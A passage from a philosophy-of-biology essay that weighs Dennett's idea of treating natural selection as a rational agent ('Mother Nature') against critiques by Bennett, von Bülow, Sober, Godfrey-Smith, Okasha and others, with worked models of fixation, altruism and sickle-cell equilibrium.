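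Bennett calls his test the unity condition. Imagine a sea creature that waves its tentacles and draws them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. A single link between a stimulus and a movement explains everything it does, so appealing to beliefs and desires adds nothing. Another animal gets food by running, swimming, climbing and killing, in response to many different sounds and smells. These episodes have no stimulus or movement in common, but in each one there was food to get and the animal did something likely to get it. Bennett thinks this shared pattern entitles us to explain the episodes by what the animal wants and thinks, whatever its ancestry.

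Dennett argued that facts about evolution help us tell when an animal is mistaken. Bennett considers an animal that snaps up flies and, now and then, a piece of bark blown past by the wind. It may be mistaking the bark for a fly, or it may be after anything small and dark. We could ask whether the snapping evolved to catch flies or small dark things in general, but we could also watch how the animal behaves at other times. If it catches flies in several other ways and passes up every other chance to eat bark, that is evidence that it wants flies and that it snapped at the bark by mistake.

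Bennett does give evolution a role. If we have seen an animal run and climb for food, we need a reason to expect it to dig when the food is underground. One reason is that its ancestors survived because they had a whole collection of mechanisms for getting food. Another is that the animal can learn. Either is enough, so a creature that learned but had never evolved could still have beliefs, though it would be biologically absurd.

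Dennett accepts this last argument and says he can't yet see how it differs from his own view. He also sees that if both criticisms are right, we could have a theory of evolution that makes no use of minds and a theory of minds that makes no use of evolution.

Dennett replies that Ringen and Bennett both contrast selection with something that doesn't exist, because no system, human or otherwise, responds to reasons perfectly. Some engineers are dull and set in their ways, and use a good solution only if it happens to occur to them. Others have brilliant insights into the reasons for and against a design. Dennett sees only differences of degree between them, and he puts selection on the same scale. A system that always did the appropriate thing would be like a frictionless bearing, an ideal that real things approach more or less closely. He thinks selection looks so different from a mind mainly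 because it is so much slower, and because we forget how much we idealize people when we describe them.

Bennett's remarks about thermostats answer this well. He allows that things can deserve an explanation in terms of thoughts to different degrees, but adds that some may not deserve one at all. A dull engineer has good ideas less often than a brilliant one, but both can consider a plan and drop it before building anything. Selection has no such stage, since even the worst variant has to live or die as an organism.

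Bennett's unity condition also seems to count against reading selection as an agent, although he doesn't use it for this and thinks evolution and individual minds have a similar abstract structure. The rule that describes the spread of dark moths also covers broken-wing dances, so no purpose is needed to unite the two traits, even though they have nothing physical in common. In this respect selection is more like the creature with the tentacles than the animal that runs, swims and climbs.

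Dennett's reply also weakens his own position. Ringen had written that, when a parasitic flatworm castrates snails, principles of optimality predict that the snails' best response will emerge. Dennett answers that they predict only that it will emerge or it won't. If it doesn't, the parasites may destroy their hosts and so themselves, or the two may go on indefinitely in a fairly stable cycle. He says all we can count on are "the rationales of hindsight". But his case for the Mother Nature idiom was that it reveals a pattern that permits prediction. The problem doesn't affect the successes with endorphins and imprinting, because those scientists were predicting what they would find in animals that had already evolved. On Dennett's own account, though, the idiom gives little help in forecasting what will evolve next.

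### Whether Mother Nature can be wrong

Von Bülow's main argument against Mother Nature is that she can't be wrong about what will work, except in trivial ways, whereas any engineer can. Von Bülow concludes that her supposed beliefs add nothing to the explanation.

He first looks for the most favourable version of the idea. If we treat selection as a single agent acting on all of life, it improves both the predator's skill at catching prey and the prey's skill at escaping, which is hard to see as a rational plan. The idea is more promising when applied to one population at a time. Mother Nature then resembles a farmer who breeds animals for a particular quality, in her case success in reproducing. She can want other things as a means to this. In one population she "believes" that good eyesight aids survival and survival aids reproduction, so she wants good eyes. In a population in dark caves,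 she "believes" that the resources are better used for something else.

Von Bülow next asks how such a belief could be false. Mother Nature presumably believes that good eyesight helps animals live longer on average. She would be wrong if animals with poor sight did better by luck, perhaps because lightning kept striking the keen-eyed ones. This could easily happen with only a few keen-eyed animals and is barely conceivable with hundreds, but it is almost impossible with large numbers over many generations. If we did seem to see it, we would look for a hidden defect in the gene for good eyesight, such as a tendency to attract lightning.

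We can always say that Mother Nature chose one quality over another because it was better for reproduction, and never have to say that she wrongly thought it was. Since the fact explains the choice, we don't need to attribute a belief to her, and without beliefs there is no need for the intentional stance. Bennett states the general principle in a footnote: if something can be neither mistaken nor ignorant, then to say it believes a thing is only to say that the thing is true.

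The argument is open to challenge from accidents, because harmful variants do sometimes take over a population. Biologists say that a variant is fixed when every member has it. In a simple model devised by the statistician Patrick Moran, a population has a constant size *N*, and one member carries a new variant with fitness *r* relative to the rest. The chance that its descendants eventually replace all the others is

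(1 − 1/*r*) / (1 − 1/*r*<sup>*N*</sup>).

The chance is 1/*N* for a variant that has no effect on fitness. The table compares this with the chance for a variant that lowers fitness by 1%, so that *r* is 0.99.

| Population size | Chance of fixation, harmless variant | Chance of fixation, harmful variant |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.58% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.00004% |

The harm hardly affects whether a trait becomes fixed in a population of ten, but it almost rules out fixation in a population of a thousand. Von Bülow is therefore right about large populations, but he goes too far in saying we can trust all the "beliefs" that have reached fixation. Dennett had already granted in 1990 that harmful traits become fixed under many conditions.

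By von Bülow's own test, a chance fixation would count as a false belief, since the animals with the worse variant did in fact do better. Von Bülow mentions a driver who wants to stop and takes the clutch for the brake. If we know about this mistake, we can expect the driver to press the same pedal at the next corner and to be alarmed by the result. But nothing similar follows from saying that Mother Nature mistook a harmful variant for a good one. If the better variant appears again, it will have the same advantage as before, despite the earlier "mistake". So the belief is idle here too, even though it is false, and this is a better ground for von Bülow's conclusion than the claim that errors almost never happen.

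Sober's definitions give a simpler description. There was selection *against* the harmful variant all along, and in a small population chance outweighed it.

A harmful gene can also spread without luck. Sober explains that two genes close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together, so selection for one can carry a harmful neighbour along. This genetic hitchhiking can happen in a large population, where von Bülow's appeal to long odds doesn't help. Animals with the harmful gene leave more young on average, so by his test Mother Nature falsely believes that the gene aids reproduction. Sober would say that there was selection *of* the harmful gene but selection *for* its neighbour. Someone who buys a cheap house with a leaking roof needn't think the leak is an advantage, and there is even less reason to attribute a mistaken belief to Mother Nature when two linked genes spread.

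A trait can also spread for a good reason and then stop being useful. Suppose the bark in the moths' wood turns pale, so that birds now find the dark moths more easily. If dark moths leave two offspring on average and pale ones three, the dark share falls through the same figures it rose through, from 55.9% to 45.8% and then to 36%. The advantage reverses as soon as dark moths become easier to find than pale ones, whereas we might expect a Mother Nature who believed that dark wings were best to hold on to that belief for a while. The population takes longer to change, and it may take very long if no pale moths are left.

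Dennett describes this sort of delay as adaptive mechanisms tracking reality while lagging slightly behind it. A defender of Mother Nature could add that a population full of dark moths preserves an outdated opinion about the colour of bark. This persistence is the most belief-like thing in any of these cases, since the old design keeps affecting what happens after it no longer fits. But it is a property of the moths and their genes, not of the process that now favours pale wings.

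An organism can be poorly suited to its surroundings without holding a false belief. A dark moth on pale bark is badly coloured, but its colour is not a belief. If a new predator ignored adult birds and ate only eggs, the broken-wing dance would leave the nest unguarded. On Dennett's account, the dance would then fail to do what it evolved to do, but the bird need not have believed anything false. Bennett's animal, by contrast, may really mistake bark for a fly, if the rest of its behaviour is complex enough to give it beliefs. In each case any fault lies with the organism or its fit to its surroundings, so changed environments give us no false beliefs to attribute to selection.

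Bennett's principle covers ignorance as well as error, but von Bülow discusses only error. An explanation that appeals to ignorance might be that Mother Nature didn't give the moths a better disguise because she had never thought of it. This seems to mean only that no moth with the better disguise had appeared. Saying that directly is again just as informative, and it is easier to check.

### A stance without beliefs or design

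Von Bülow also rejects the view that selection, even if it has no beliefs, is a kind of machine for producing adaptations. He doesn't see how anyone could infer one part of the process from another, as an archaeologist infers a hammer's handle from its head. Selection is also slow and wasteful, and mutations arise without regard to what would help. If regularly producing adaptations were enough to give selection a function, then anything would have the function of doing whatever it regularly does.

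This is a good reason not to call selection well designed, but it may apply less to the machinery that selection depends on. The enzymes that repair DNA are themselves adaptations, and they affect how many new variants appear. A biologist can reasonably take the design stance toward these enzymes, but the differences in births and deaths among the animals that have them still wouldn't be a design.

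Von Bülow's alternative, the selection stance, keeps only the idea of a process that persistently favours some quality and whatever promotes it. In the wood example, the individuals are moths, the types are dark and pale, and the quality is reproductive success. Taking this stance means assuming that the better types will become more common in the long run. It doesn't require a chooser, or a process with parts suited to its work. Von Bülow treats a supply of new variation as optional for selection, though evolution needs it to keep producing new designs.

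Von Bülow doesn't want to invent a stance for a single case, so he looks for other cases. Immune systems produce antibodies at random and favour those that react strongly to an infection. In operant conditioning, an animal repeats behaviour that has had good results. Wasserman (2025), in *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection*, similarly compares Darwin with B. F. Skinner, the psychologist who studied such conditioning. He suggests that the connotations of the word "selection" may be one reason people keep finding minds in these processes. Von Bülow even considers the increase of entropy in physics, where the favoured quality is likelihood. He calls this example rather boring, but it shows how little the stance requires. If the stance fits entropy as well as eyes, it can't by itself explain what is special about eyes.

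Applied to the bird with the supposedly broken wing, the selection stance relies on a chain of facts about what promotes what:

- A bird whose chicks die leaves fewer descendants, so it does better if it can prevent this.
- A predator near the nest endangers the chicks, so it helps to lure the predator away.
- A bird can lure the predator away if the predator takes it for easy prey.
- The predator will take it for easy prey if the bird attracts its attention and appears to have a broken wing.

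Each link holds only on average, and only if the drawbacks aren't too great. Together the links contain everything in the monologue Dennett wrote for the bird, but nobody is thinking it. For von Bülow, links like these are the free-floating rationales. They lead to selection for the dance whether or not anyone has beliefs about them.

The predator's mind is still part of the causal chain, since the bird has to look like easy prey to it. Von Bülow admits that we can't discover such links from the selection stance alone. To learn what is good for what, we have to take the design stance, and sometimes the intentional stance, toward possible organisms and compare how well they would do. We might imagine one bird that drags its wing and another that stays on the nest, and ask how a hungry fox would respond to each. But he insists that we take these stances only toward the birds and the fox, never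 toward natural selection itself.

This is a large admission, because the selection stance by itself predicts only that types which reproduce well will become common. Everything more specific comes from thinking about animals in ways that Dennett recommended. Dennett could say that this is what he meant by consulting Mother Nature, but von Bülow's version assumes one fewer agent. The fox has eyes and an appetite whatever we think about selection, so we can mention what it perceives and wants without assuming anything new. Mother Nature would be an additional agent, and she adds nothing to the explanation once we have compared the birds.

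Von Bülow suspects that Dennett keeps Mother Nature because he wants the rationales to be real and thinks this requires someone to appreciate them. Von Bülow answers that a pattern is real if some possible agent could recognize and use it, which is close to what Dennett says about real patterns. He also warns of a regress. If every design required a rational designer, Mother Nature would need one too, because a rational agent is an outstanding example of design. We avoid this regress if we can speak of design without presupposing an agent. Millikan (2021), in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, likewise treats the design stance as more basic than the intentional stance.

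### Whether the middle position is stable

Dennett's warning that there was no stable intermediate position doesn't count against Sober and von Bülow as it stands, since both accept that selection discriminates. Their position lies between giving up functions and treating selection as an agent, and Dennett's argument against it depends on what he takes the alternatives to be. In 1993 he wrote that we can always avoid intentional language "in principle" and settle for "brute physical stance mechanism". Fisher's model of the sex ratio is neither intentional language nor brute mechanism, since it includes no one's reasons and leaves out nearly all the physical detail.

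The middle position would be unstable if its supporters had to give up functions or bring the agent back. Sober's definitions avoid the first problem by making a claim about function a claim about causes, which can be true or false and which biologists can sometimes test. The second problem is more serious in practice, because Dennett stresses how hard it is to establish actual cases of selection for a trait, and nobody can repeat the experiment with Jurassic horseshoe crabs. Biologists then have to argue from what would have been a good design, but "good" here means good for the crab, not for selection. The middle position is therefore stable as an account of what is true about selection, though its supporters still rely on Dennett's method to discover many of those truths.

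## Godfrey-Smith and Okasha on the dangers of treating evolution as an agent

Biologists might keep talking about Mother Nature because it helps them think, even if it adds nothing to what is true about selection. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argued against this habit of thinking about evolution in terms of agents in his 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) debated the book in three reviews, published under the book's title with Godfrey-Smith's replies. Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology, later defended part of the habit in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). He thinks biologists can often treat an organism as an agent but should stop treating selection as one.

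### From a useful habit to a theory of evolution

Veit (2021), in *Agential thinking*, starts from Godfrey-Smith's description of people who see evolution as a contest between entities with agendas, goals and strategies. Godfrey-Smith grants that this view helps them find explanations, but calls it "something of a trap" because it tends to mislead them about foundational questions and they find it hard to stop thinking this way. Veit complains that neither Godfrey-Smith nor Okasha says exactly what agential thinking is, and proposes defining it as modelling an entity or process as making a choice in order to achieve a goal. Talk of functions alone doesn't meet this definition, because it doesn't involve a choice.

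Agent talk is attractive because people are good at working out what others want and how they will try to get it. The biologist David Haig, who helped to predict where genomic imprinting would occur, calls such talk "a way for us to be smart" about evolutionary problems. Godfrey-Smith quotes this remark, but he thinks talk of benefits and agendas has a peculiar psychological power, and that we shouldn't always trust the feeling of understanding it gives us.

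He calls the resulting condition "Darwinian paranoia", a name he borrows from Richard Francis, who used it in 2004. Someone who has it tends to look for a motive or a scheme behind everything that evolves. Just as a paranoid person can't accept that a friend forgot to phone, a biologist with Darwinian paranoia would be reluctant to accept that a trait spread by drift, because that explanation leaves out whose agenda the trait serves.

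Godfrey-Smith thinks two kinds of story about agents are especially tempting. In one, a large, kindly agent arranges everything for the best, as in many religions or the idea that the whole earth is a living organism. In the other, small hidden agents pursue plans that conflict with our own. His examples include demons, Freud's id and the "selfish genes" that Richard Dawkins made famous in 1976. Dawkins described genes as the real competitors in evolution and organisms as their vehicles. Godfrey-Smith replies that genes are only one of many kinds of thing that vary, inherit features and reproduce at different rates. Cells, organisms and sometimes groups do too, so he sees no reason to think evolution is really about genes.

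The On Memetics blog post *Reply to Peter Godfrey-Smith on selfish memes* (2013) argues that selection on genes and selection on groups are two ways of looking at the same events. The blogger compares them to atomic physics and ballistics, neither of which disproves the other. This is a fair point, but the blogger then describes the gene's view as the most complete one available and insists that it "really is what's going on". Godfrey-Smith warns against this step from a helpful way of looking at evolution to a claim about what evolution fundamentally is.

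Godfrey-Smith objects to treating evolution as a contest between agents. Mother Nature is not quite his target, because she would be running the contest rather than taking part in it. His argument still bears on her, because in both cases people explain the outcome by the interests of an agent behind the process.

### Dennett asks for bad examples

In his review, "Homunculi Rule", Dennett calls the book the best in the philosophy of biology that he had read in a long time. But he thinks its case against agent talk lacks evidence. He had expected "a parade of Bad Examples", in which such talk led biologists on a fruitless search or kept them from seeing a simpler truth, and he found none.

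Dennett found mostly what he calls "ratherings" in Francis's book. A rathering is a claim that one thing is true rather than another, when both could be true. Francis often implies that biologists should study how bodies develop instead of what their features are for, and Dennett asks why they can't do both. He considers "Darwinian paranoia" brilliant propaganda that gets in the way of serious discussion. Transposons, for example, are stretches of DNA that copy themselves around the genome, and other genetic elements suppress them. A molecular biologist might find it helpful to think strategically about this arms race, and Dennett thinks she would be astonished to learn that this made her paranoid.

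Dennett also accuses Godfrey-Smith of a double standard. Godfrey-Smith himself writes that larger units "suppress" the evolution of the cells inside them, that a group has ways of "dealing with" a problem, and that its members must bring their "reproductive interests" into line. This language is partly literal and partly metaphorical, but Dennett regards the mixture as "a feature, not a bug". He thinks Darwin taught us not to expect a sharp line between real agents and things that only resemble them.

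Bennett had already pointed out that some things may not deserve an explanation in terms of thoughts, even if the differences are of degree. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, gives the example of *Portia* spiders, which take long detours to reach their prey even when they lose sight of it on the way. They look around carefully before setting off, as if planning a route, but experiments show that they choose each direction by a simple rule about the horizontal lines in view. Explaining the detours by the spider's plans would be wrong and would make the right explanation harder to find.

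Dennett also has a political worry. He thinks biologists encourage people to doubt evolution when they deny that living things are designed. He once overheard a medical student in a bar ask how anybody could believe in evolution after learning how intricate the machinery for copying DNA is. Godfrey-Smith had said that thinking in terms of purposes misled people for centuries, and Dennett replies that William Harvey, who discovered the circulation of the blood, wasn't wrong about what the heart is for. But Harvey's discovery supports talk of functions, which doesn't require an agent.

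In his reply, Godfrey-Smith says that he probably didn't make his target clear enough in his book. He doesn't object to selection, adaptation or the search for optimal designs, and he accepts reasoning in which a biologist imagines a population, adds a mutation and asks what would happen to it. He opposes only the view that evolution is a contest between underlying agents, which persist while the material things around them come and go. He defends "suppress" and "prevent", two of the phrases Dennett picked out, as ordinary words for causes, but admits that two others, "dealing with" a problem and "reproductive interests", do suggest agents.

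Godfrey-Smith also makes a larger concession, that no argument of principle can refute people who use agent talk purely because it has worked so far. A critic would have to compare the good and bad results of research that relied on it with the results of other methods, and he agrees that his book doesn't do this. But he thinks people usually connect agent talk with a theory of how evolution works, and then general arguments can count against it. Dennett, for example, calls the question "Cui bono?" (Latin for "who benefits?") central to *all* evolutionary thinking, which is a much stronger claim than that the question often helps.

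Another reviewer, the evolutionary biologist David Queller, gives a good example of how thinking in terms of agents helps. Suppose a gene makes an animal behave in a way that gives a full sibling one extra offspring but leaves a half-sibling with three fewer. To work out whether selection will favour the gene, Queller imagines it as an agent that wants to spread. A full sibling has a one-half chance of sharing a rare gene by descent, and a half-sibling has a one-quarter chance. The gene therefore gains ½ × 1 = 0.5 and loses ¼ × 3 = 0.75, so selection will oppose it. A full genetic model would take much longer. Queller accepts that this shortcut doesn't help with drift and can fail when we don't know how genes produce a trait, as with sickle-cell disease. Someone could do the same sum without imagining that genes want anything, but might be slower to think of it.

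### Altruists that never help their own kind

Godfrey-Smith can't object to agent talk used only as a heuristic, so he needs a case where it goes beyond ordinary reasoning about selection and leads to a mistake. He chooses altruism, which biologists define as behaviour that helps others reproduce but reduces the animal's own reproduction. He thinks altruism can survive if the help goes mostly to individuals that tend to pass the behaviour on. A believer in hidden agents would add that some selfish entity must persist beneath the altruism and benefit from it. A 2009 paper by Jeff Fletcher and Michael Doebeli describes a population that has no such entity.

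The creatures in their example reproduce without sex and carry one copy of each gene. Some have a gene *A* that makes them release a useful chemical, which their neighbours can use. Others have a gene *B*, at a different place in the genome, that does the same thing by another route. The two routes interfere with each other, so any creature with both genes dies. The rest are free-riders, which have neither gene and release nothing. Carriers of *A* always live beside carriers of *B*, and free-riders live beside free-riders.

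Suppose, for illustration, that the creatures live in pairs and that each has two offspring if neither releases the chemical. A helper that releases it has one fewer offspring, and its partner has two more. A carrier of *A* paired with a carrier of *B* therefore has 2 − 1 + 2 = 3 offspring, and so does its partner. Free-riders have two. If the population starts with 100 carriers of *A*, 100 carriers of *B* and 800 free-riders, the next generation has 300, 300 and 1,600. The table compares these results with those of random pairing.

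| How the creatures pair | Offspring per helper | Offspring per free-rider | Helpers now | Helpers in next generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* with *B*, free-riders together | 3 | 2 | 20% | 27.3% |
| At random | 1.4 | 2.4 | 20% | 12.7% |

More generally, let *c* be the cost of helping and *b* the benefit to the partner. Let *h* be the chance that a helper's partner is also a helper, and *f* the chance that a free-rider's partner is one. Compared with a creature left alone, a helper gains *bh* − *c* on average and a free-rider gains *bf*. Helping therefore spreads when

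*b*(*h* − *f*) > *c*.

In the first row of the table, *h* is 1 and *f* is 0, so the left side is 2 and the cost is 1. With random pairing, *h* and *f* are equal, so the left side is 0.

*A* spreads even though its carriers never help another carrier of *A*, and the same is true of *B*. Godfrey-Smith says that someone who thought altruism needed a selfish beneficiary would find none here and wrongly expect the altruists to die out.

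An obvious reply is that both kinds benefit, since *A* and *B* help each other, so this looks like reciprocal altruism, which Dawkins and others have long included in the gene's-eye view. Godfrey-Smith answers that reciprocity is part of ordinary thinking about selection. Calling *A* and *B* selfish beneficiaries only repeats that both do well, and calling them a partnership adds nothing true to the fact that they live side by side and each helps the other.

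His answer is right about what explains the result, because the inequality depends on who lives beside whom and doesn't refer to a beneficiary. But the example is a weaker objection to agent talk than he suggests. It refutes the rule that help must return to copies of the gene that caused it, though a biologist who merely asked "who benefits?" could look at the pairs, answer "both", and correctly expect both genes to spread. The example also doesn't show anyone actually making the mistake, so it isn't the sort of evidence Dennett was asking for.

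### Agents that are hard to count

Godfrey-Smith thinks that if evolution is a contest between genes, we should be able to say roughly how many genes are competing, and that we usually can't. Dawkins and the biologist George Williams defined a gene as any stretch of DNA on which selection acts several or many times faster than mutation and reshuffling change it. Some stretches qualify under "several" but not under "many", and genes can overlap or lie inside one another. Under this definition, a change in the environment could also create some genes and abolish others overnight without any change in the DNA.

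Queller proposes treating the smallest site that varies, often a single chemical letter of DNA, as the gene. This gives genes definite boundaries, but each site can then hold only one of four letters. Once all four are present in the population, selection at that site can make one more common than another but can't produce anything new. Even the ability to make a single protein would depend on many agents, each competing in a separate population. Godfrey-Smith calls this "Darwinian atomism", and it is hard to see how an agent with only four possible states could have a strategy.

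He also doubts that evolution needs anything that persists as Dawkins's genes do. If tall parents tend to have tall children, selection can make a population taller even if no unit passes exactly from one generation to the next. Queller agrees, but Dennett wants to see a mechanism that could do this without some faithful copying hidden inside it.

Dennett prefers to treat a gene as information, which can survive in many copies as a poem does. He imagines a couple, Herb and Alice, who have a computer combine their genetic sequences. A laboratory builds the resulting DNA and puts it into an egg, which grows into a boy called Hal. Dennett and Godfrey-Smith agree that Hal is the couple's child. Dennett concludes that reproduction is basically the transmission of information. Godfrey-Smith replies that a computer could also blend descriptions of their faces and build a robot from the result. Using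 a computer to recreate a structure doesn't show that the structure is usually recreated by processing information.

Godfrey-Smith admits that some genes are a problem for his view. Certain transposons travel through the genome as units, and some groups of genes that get into more than half of an organism's sperm or eggs are protected from being broken up. These have clearer boundaries than most genes. They also spread at the expense of the organism that carries them, and Okasha thinks that when this happens, it no longer makes sense to treat the organism as a single agent.

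### Okasha on products and process

A cactus's spines protect it from animals that would eat it. A biologist might say that the cactus wants to survive and uses its spines for that purpose, or that natural selection wanted the cactus to survive and gave it spines. Wilson, in a review of Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, considers this distinction between the products of selection and the process one of the book's main contributions. Okasha thinks treating the products as agents is often justified, but treating the process as one tends to cause confusion.

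One of his reasons is that selection has no foresight. He says this in an interview with Carroll, *Samir Okasha on the Philosophy of Agency and Evolution*, but adds that there is no reason to deny that a salmon has a goal when it swims thousands of kilometres back to the stream where it hatched. Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, agrees that talk of selection as an agent has too often led people to think that evolution has a direction, and notes that Darwin was uneasy about his own use of such language.

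This is a good reason for teachers and popular writers to be careful, but it isn't an argument against Dennett, who also denies that selection looks ahead. Okasha's work on fitness is more of a threat to his view. If selection were an agent, its goal would presumably be to make organisms as fit as possible. Okasha examined the main mathematical arguments that selection maximizes fitness and found that they depend on restrictive assumptions, which don't always hold. In the altruist example, selection lowers average fitness. When the altruists pair at random, the population begins with an average of 2.2 offspring each. Selection favours the type that is doing better at each step, so the helpers disappear and the average falls towards 2.

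Okasha defends treating organisms as agents, although he usually doesn't mean it literally. For example, worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers. Saying that they want the queen's offspring to be reared instead is a way of explaining why the behaviour evolved. A bee's nervous system is too simple for this to describe what is happening inside it. Okasha warns that people easily confuse why the behaviour evolved with what makes the bee do it now.

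Okasha thinks that talking about an animal's goals adds something to saying that egg-eating has a function, because a function belongs to a single trait while a goal belongs to the whole animal. When we say what an animal is trying to do, we assume that its traits evolved because they all contribute to one goal, its fitness. Okasha calls this unity of purpose. We assume something similar about people, since we can't make sense of someone's actions if their aims conflict too much.

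He tests the idea on animals in which the unity partly breaks down.

- Some males of the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* carry genes on the X chromosome that disrupt the production of sperm with a Y chromosome. This helps the X chromosome to spread, but leaves the fly with far fewer working sperm. Most of the fly's other traits help it reproduce.
- An ant infected with a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps its jaws to the tip. This helps the fluke, which needs a sheep to swallow the ant. The ant's foraging still serves the ant.
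- Okasha imagines a gene that makes a female mouse kill any of her pups that don't carry it. The gene could spread, but we couldn't explain the killing by saying that the mouse was trying to leave surviving young.

In each case we can still say why the trait evolved, but we will misunderstand the animal if we assume that everything it does serves one goal. Such conflicts are usually limited, because organisms have evolved ways to suppress them. Okasha concludes that there is usually "a real pattern in nature" that we capture by treating an organism as an agent, and that we would miss if we talked only about functions. Dennett made the same kind of claim for Mother Nature, but Okasha's pattern is in the organism, and he can say when we should expect not to find it.

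The same condition gives us another reason to doubt that Mother Nature is an agent. Selection produced both the fly's mating behaviour and the genes that ruin his sperm. If one agent was responsible for both, she wanted the fly to reproduce and also wanted to destroy much of his sperm. We could say instead that she wanted each gene to spread as far as it could, but then we would no longer know what to expect of the fly.

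Wilson thinks Okasha makes unity of purpose sound too strict, since human beings often have conflicting aims and we still treat them as agents. In some flowering plants, genes in the mitochondria, the parts of the cell that supply energy, stop the plant from producing pollen. These genes pass only through the mother, so they lose nothing when the plant makes no pollen. Okasha says that sterility can be a goal of the genes but not of the plant. Wilson asks why we shouldn't say that the plant tolerates it, or has decided on the whole to put up with it.

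Wilson is right that unity comes in degrees, and Okasha accepts that it need only be approximate. But the tolerant plant doesn't help the case for agents. If we can describe any damaging trait as one the plant has decided to tolerate, the description will fit whatever we find and won't help us predict anything.

Wilson's other example is more difficult. In the red fire ant, workers with one genetic makeup behead queens with another, probably recognizing them by smell. We could treat the agent as a gene whose goal is to eliminate its rival, or we could treat the workers as the agents, since they do the beheading. Wilson doubts that we can use Okasha's condition to choose between these readings.

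### What an optimum requires

The journal *Metascience* published a symposium on Okasha's book in 2019. Dennett welcomed it and thought it might become the classic text for biologists who can't resist talking about functions and agents. Hannah Rubin, a philosopher who works on evolutionary game theory, defended treating the process of selection as an agent. Veit doubts that the book will become a classic text, arguing that most biologists don't find agent talk controversial enough to need one.

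The evolutionary biologist Andy Gardner is the most critical of the three. In *The agent concept is a scientific tool* (2019), he argues that usefulness justifies a scientific concept, not "philosophical tidiness". Okasha had found it odd to treat things as having properties they lack. Gardner replies that scientists do this all the time. Physicists use point masses, and biologists who study rabbits find it convenient to treat the number of rabbits as a complex number.

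Gardner also argues that biologists need agents to predict traits by working out what would be best. He says a trait can have a best value only if some agent has a goal, since "best" means best for achieving that goal.

He is right that a biologist has to decide whose reproduction to count. What is best for one animal may be bad for its group, so the choice affects the prediction. But this doesn't require us to posit an agent. For the bird that lays four eggs, we only had to know to count surviving chicks, not that the bird or anything else wanted them.

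Gardner thinks theory can identify the agent. He appeals to R. A. Fisher's 1930 "fundamental theorem", which relates the increase in fitness due to selection to the inherited variation in fitness. He thinks it shows that the individual organism is the agent and that its agenda is to maximize its fitness. Veit reports that Okasha, in *Reply to Dennett, Gardner and Rubin* (2019), accuses Gardner of reading his own agenda into Fisher. Veit adds that Gardner presents himself as the practical scientist but relies here on a theoretical argument. Okasha, by contrast, had said that biologists must justify adaptationism with evidence.

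Gardner and the other defenders of gene agents don't agree about what a gene is. Dawkins's selfish gene is a type, with copies in many bodies. Gardner means an individual piece of DNA, which may do best by helping its copies elsewhere. He points out that only an individual piece, not a type, can have come from the mother or the father, and the argument about imprinting depends on which parent it came from.

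Gardner's essay gives little support to Dennett's idea of Mother Nature. Gardner wants biologists to be free to treat organisms, and sometimes genes or groups, as agents, all of which reproduce. He doesn't claim that treating selection itself as an agent leads to better predictions.

### Rosenberg's denial of all purposes

The philosopher Alex Rosenberg rejects purposes in nature altogether, whereas Okasha and Godfrey-Smith both leave some room for them. Like Francis, Rosenberg has a rude name for people who look for purposes in evolution, and he compares them to conspiracy theorists. As Veit quotes him, he argues that physics has ruled out purposes since Newton and that the physical facts fix all the facts. He concludes that there are no purposes in biology, human affairs or human thought.

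Rosenberg denies that beliefs and desires exist, a position philosophers call eliminative materialism. This puts him at the opposite extreme from Dennett, who wrote in 2017 that the living world is "utterly saturated" with purpose and reasons. If Rosenberg is right, treating a chess player as an agent is as much a mistake as treating selection as one.

Rosenberg's conclusion doesn't follow from his premises. The rules of Conway's Game of Life fix everything on the grid, but there are still gliders on it. The physical facts could fix all the facts about purposes in the same way, by making it true that a player wants to win. To rule this out, Rosenberg would have to show that no arrangement of physical things could amount to having a purpose, which Dennett and most of his critics deny. They disagree about which arrangements are enough. Humans are the clearest case of things with purposes, and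 Godfrey-Smith and Okasha can say that selection lacks purposes only because they think other things have them.

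## Where selection departs from what a rational agent would choose

If selection behaves like a rational agent, a biologist should be able to predict what will evolve by asking what such an agent would choose. Sober examined this method in a 1998 essay, *Three Differences between Deliberation and Evolution*, and named it the heuristic of personification. According to this heuristic, when selection controls which of several traits evolves in a population, a trait will evolve if and only if a rational agent who wanted to be as fit as possible would choose it over the others.

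Because of the condition about control, a harmful trait that spreads by drift does not count against the heuristic. The agent also has to choose from a list, so it doesn't matter that moths would be better off with a disguise no moth has ever had. Under these conditions, the heuristic works well for the moths in the wood. Where the bark is dark, an agent who wanted offspring would choose dark wings over pale ones, and dark wings spread. The heuristic is less reliable when a trait's success depends on how genes combine or on what other individuals do.

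### Sickle-cell disease

One human gene for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, has a common version *A* and a rarer version *S*. Everyone inherits one copy from each parent. People with two copies of *A* have normal blood cells but catch malaria easily, and people with two copies of *S* have sickle-cell disease. People with one of each are largely protected from malaria and don't have sickle-cell disease. Suppose that where malaria is common, the relative fitnesses of *AA*, *AS* and *SS* are 0.9, 1 and 0.2.

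An agent who could hand out genotypes freely would make everyone *AS*. To find out what selection does, let *q* be the share of *S* among all copies of the gene, and suppose that people choose partners without regard to it. A copy of *S* then sits beside an *A* with probability 1 − *q* and beside another *S* with probability *q*. The average fitnesses of people carrying each version are

for *S*: (1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × 0.2

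for *A*: (1 − *q*) × 0.9 + *q* × 1.

*S* becomes more common as long as its average is higher. The two averages are equal when 0.1(1 − *q*) = 0.8*q*, which gives

*q* = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8) = 1/9, or about 11%.

| Genotype | Fitness | Share of births when *q* is 1/9 |
|---|---|---|
| *AA* | 0.9 | 79.0% |
| *AS* | 1 | 19.8% |
| *SS* | 0.2 | 1.2% |

Only about one person in five has the fittest genotype, and about 120 of every 10,000 children are born with the disease. These proportions stay the same as long as the fitnesses of the genotypes don't change.

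A defender of the heuristic can reply that nobody could have kept everyone *AS*. Two *AS* parents have *AA*, *AS* and *SS* children in the proportions one to two to one, so after one generation average fitness at birth would be only 0.775. A fairer comparison is with an agent who can choose how common *S* is but has to leave the pairing of genes to chance.

| Share of *S* | 0% | 5% | 11.1% | 20% | 50% |
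|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fitness | 0.900 | 0.908 | 0.911 | 0.904 | 0.775 |

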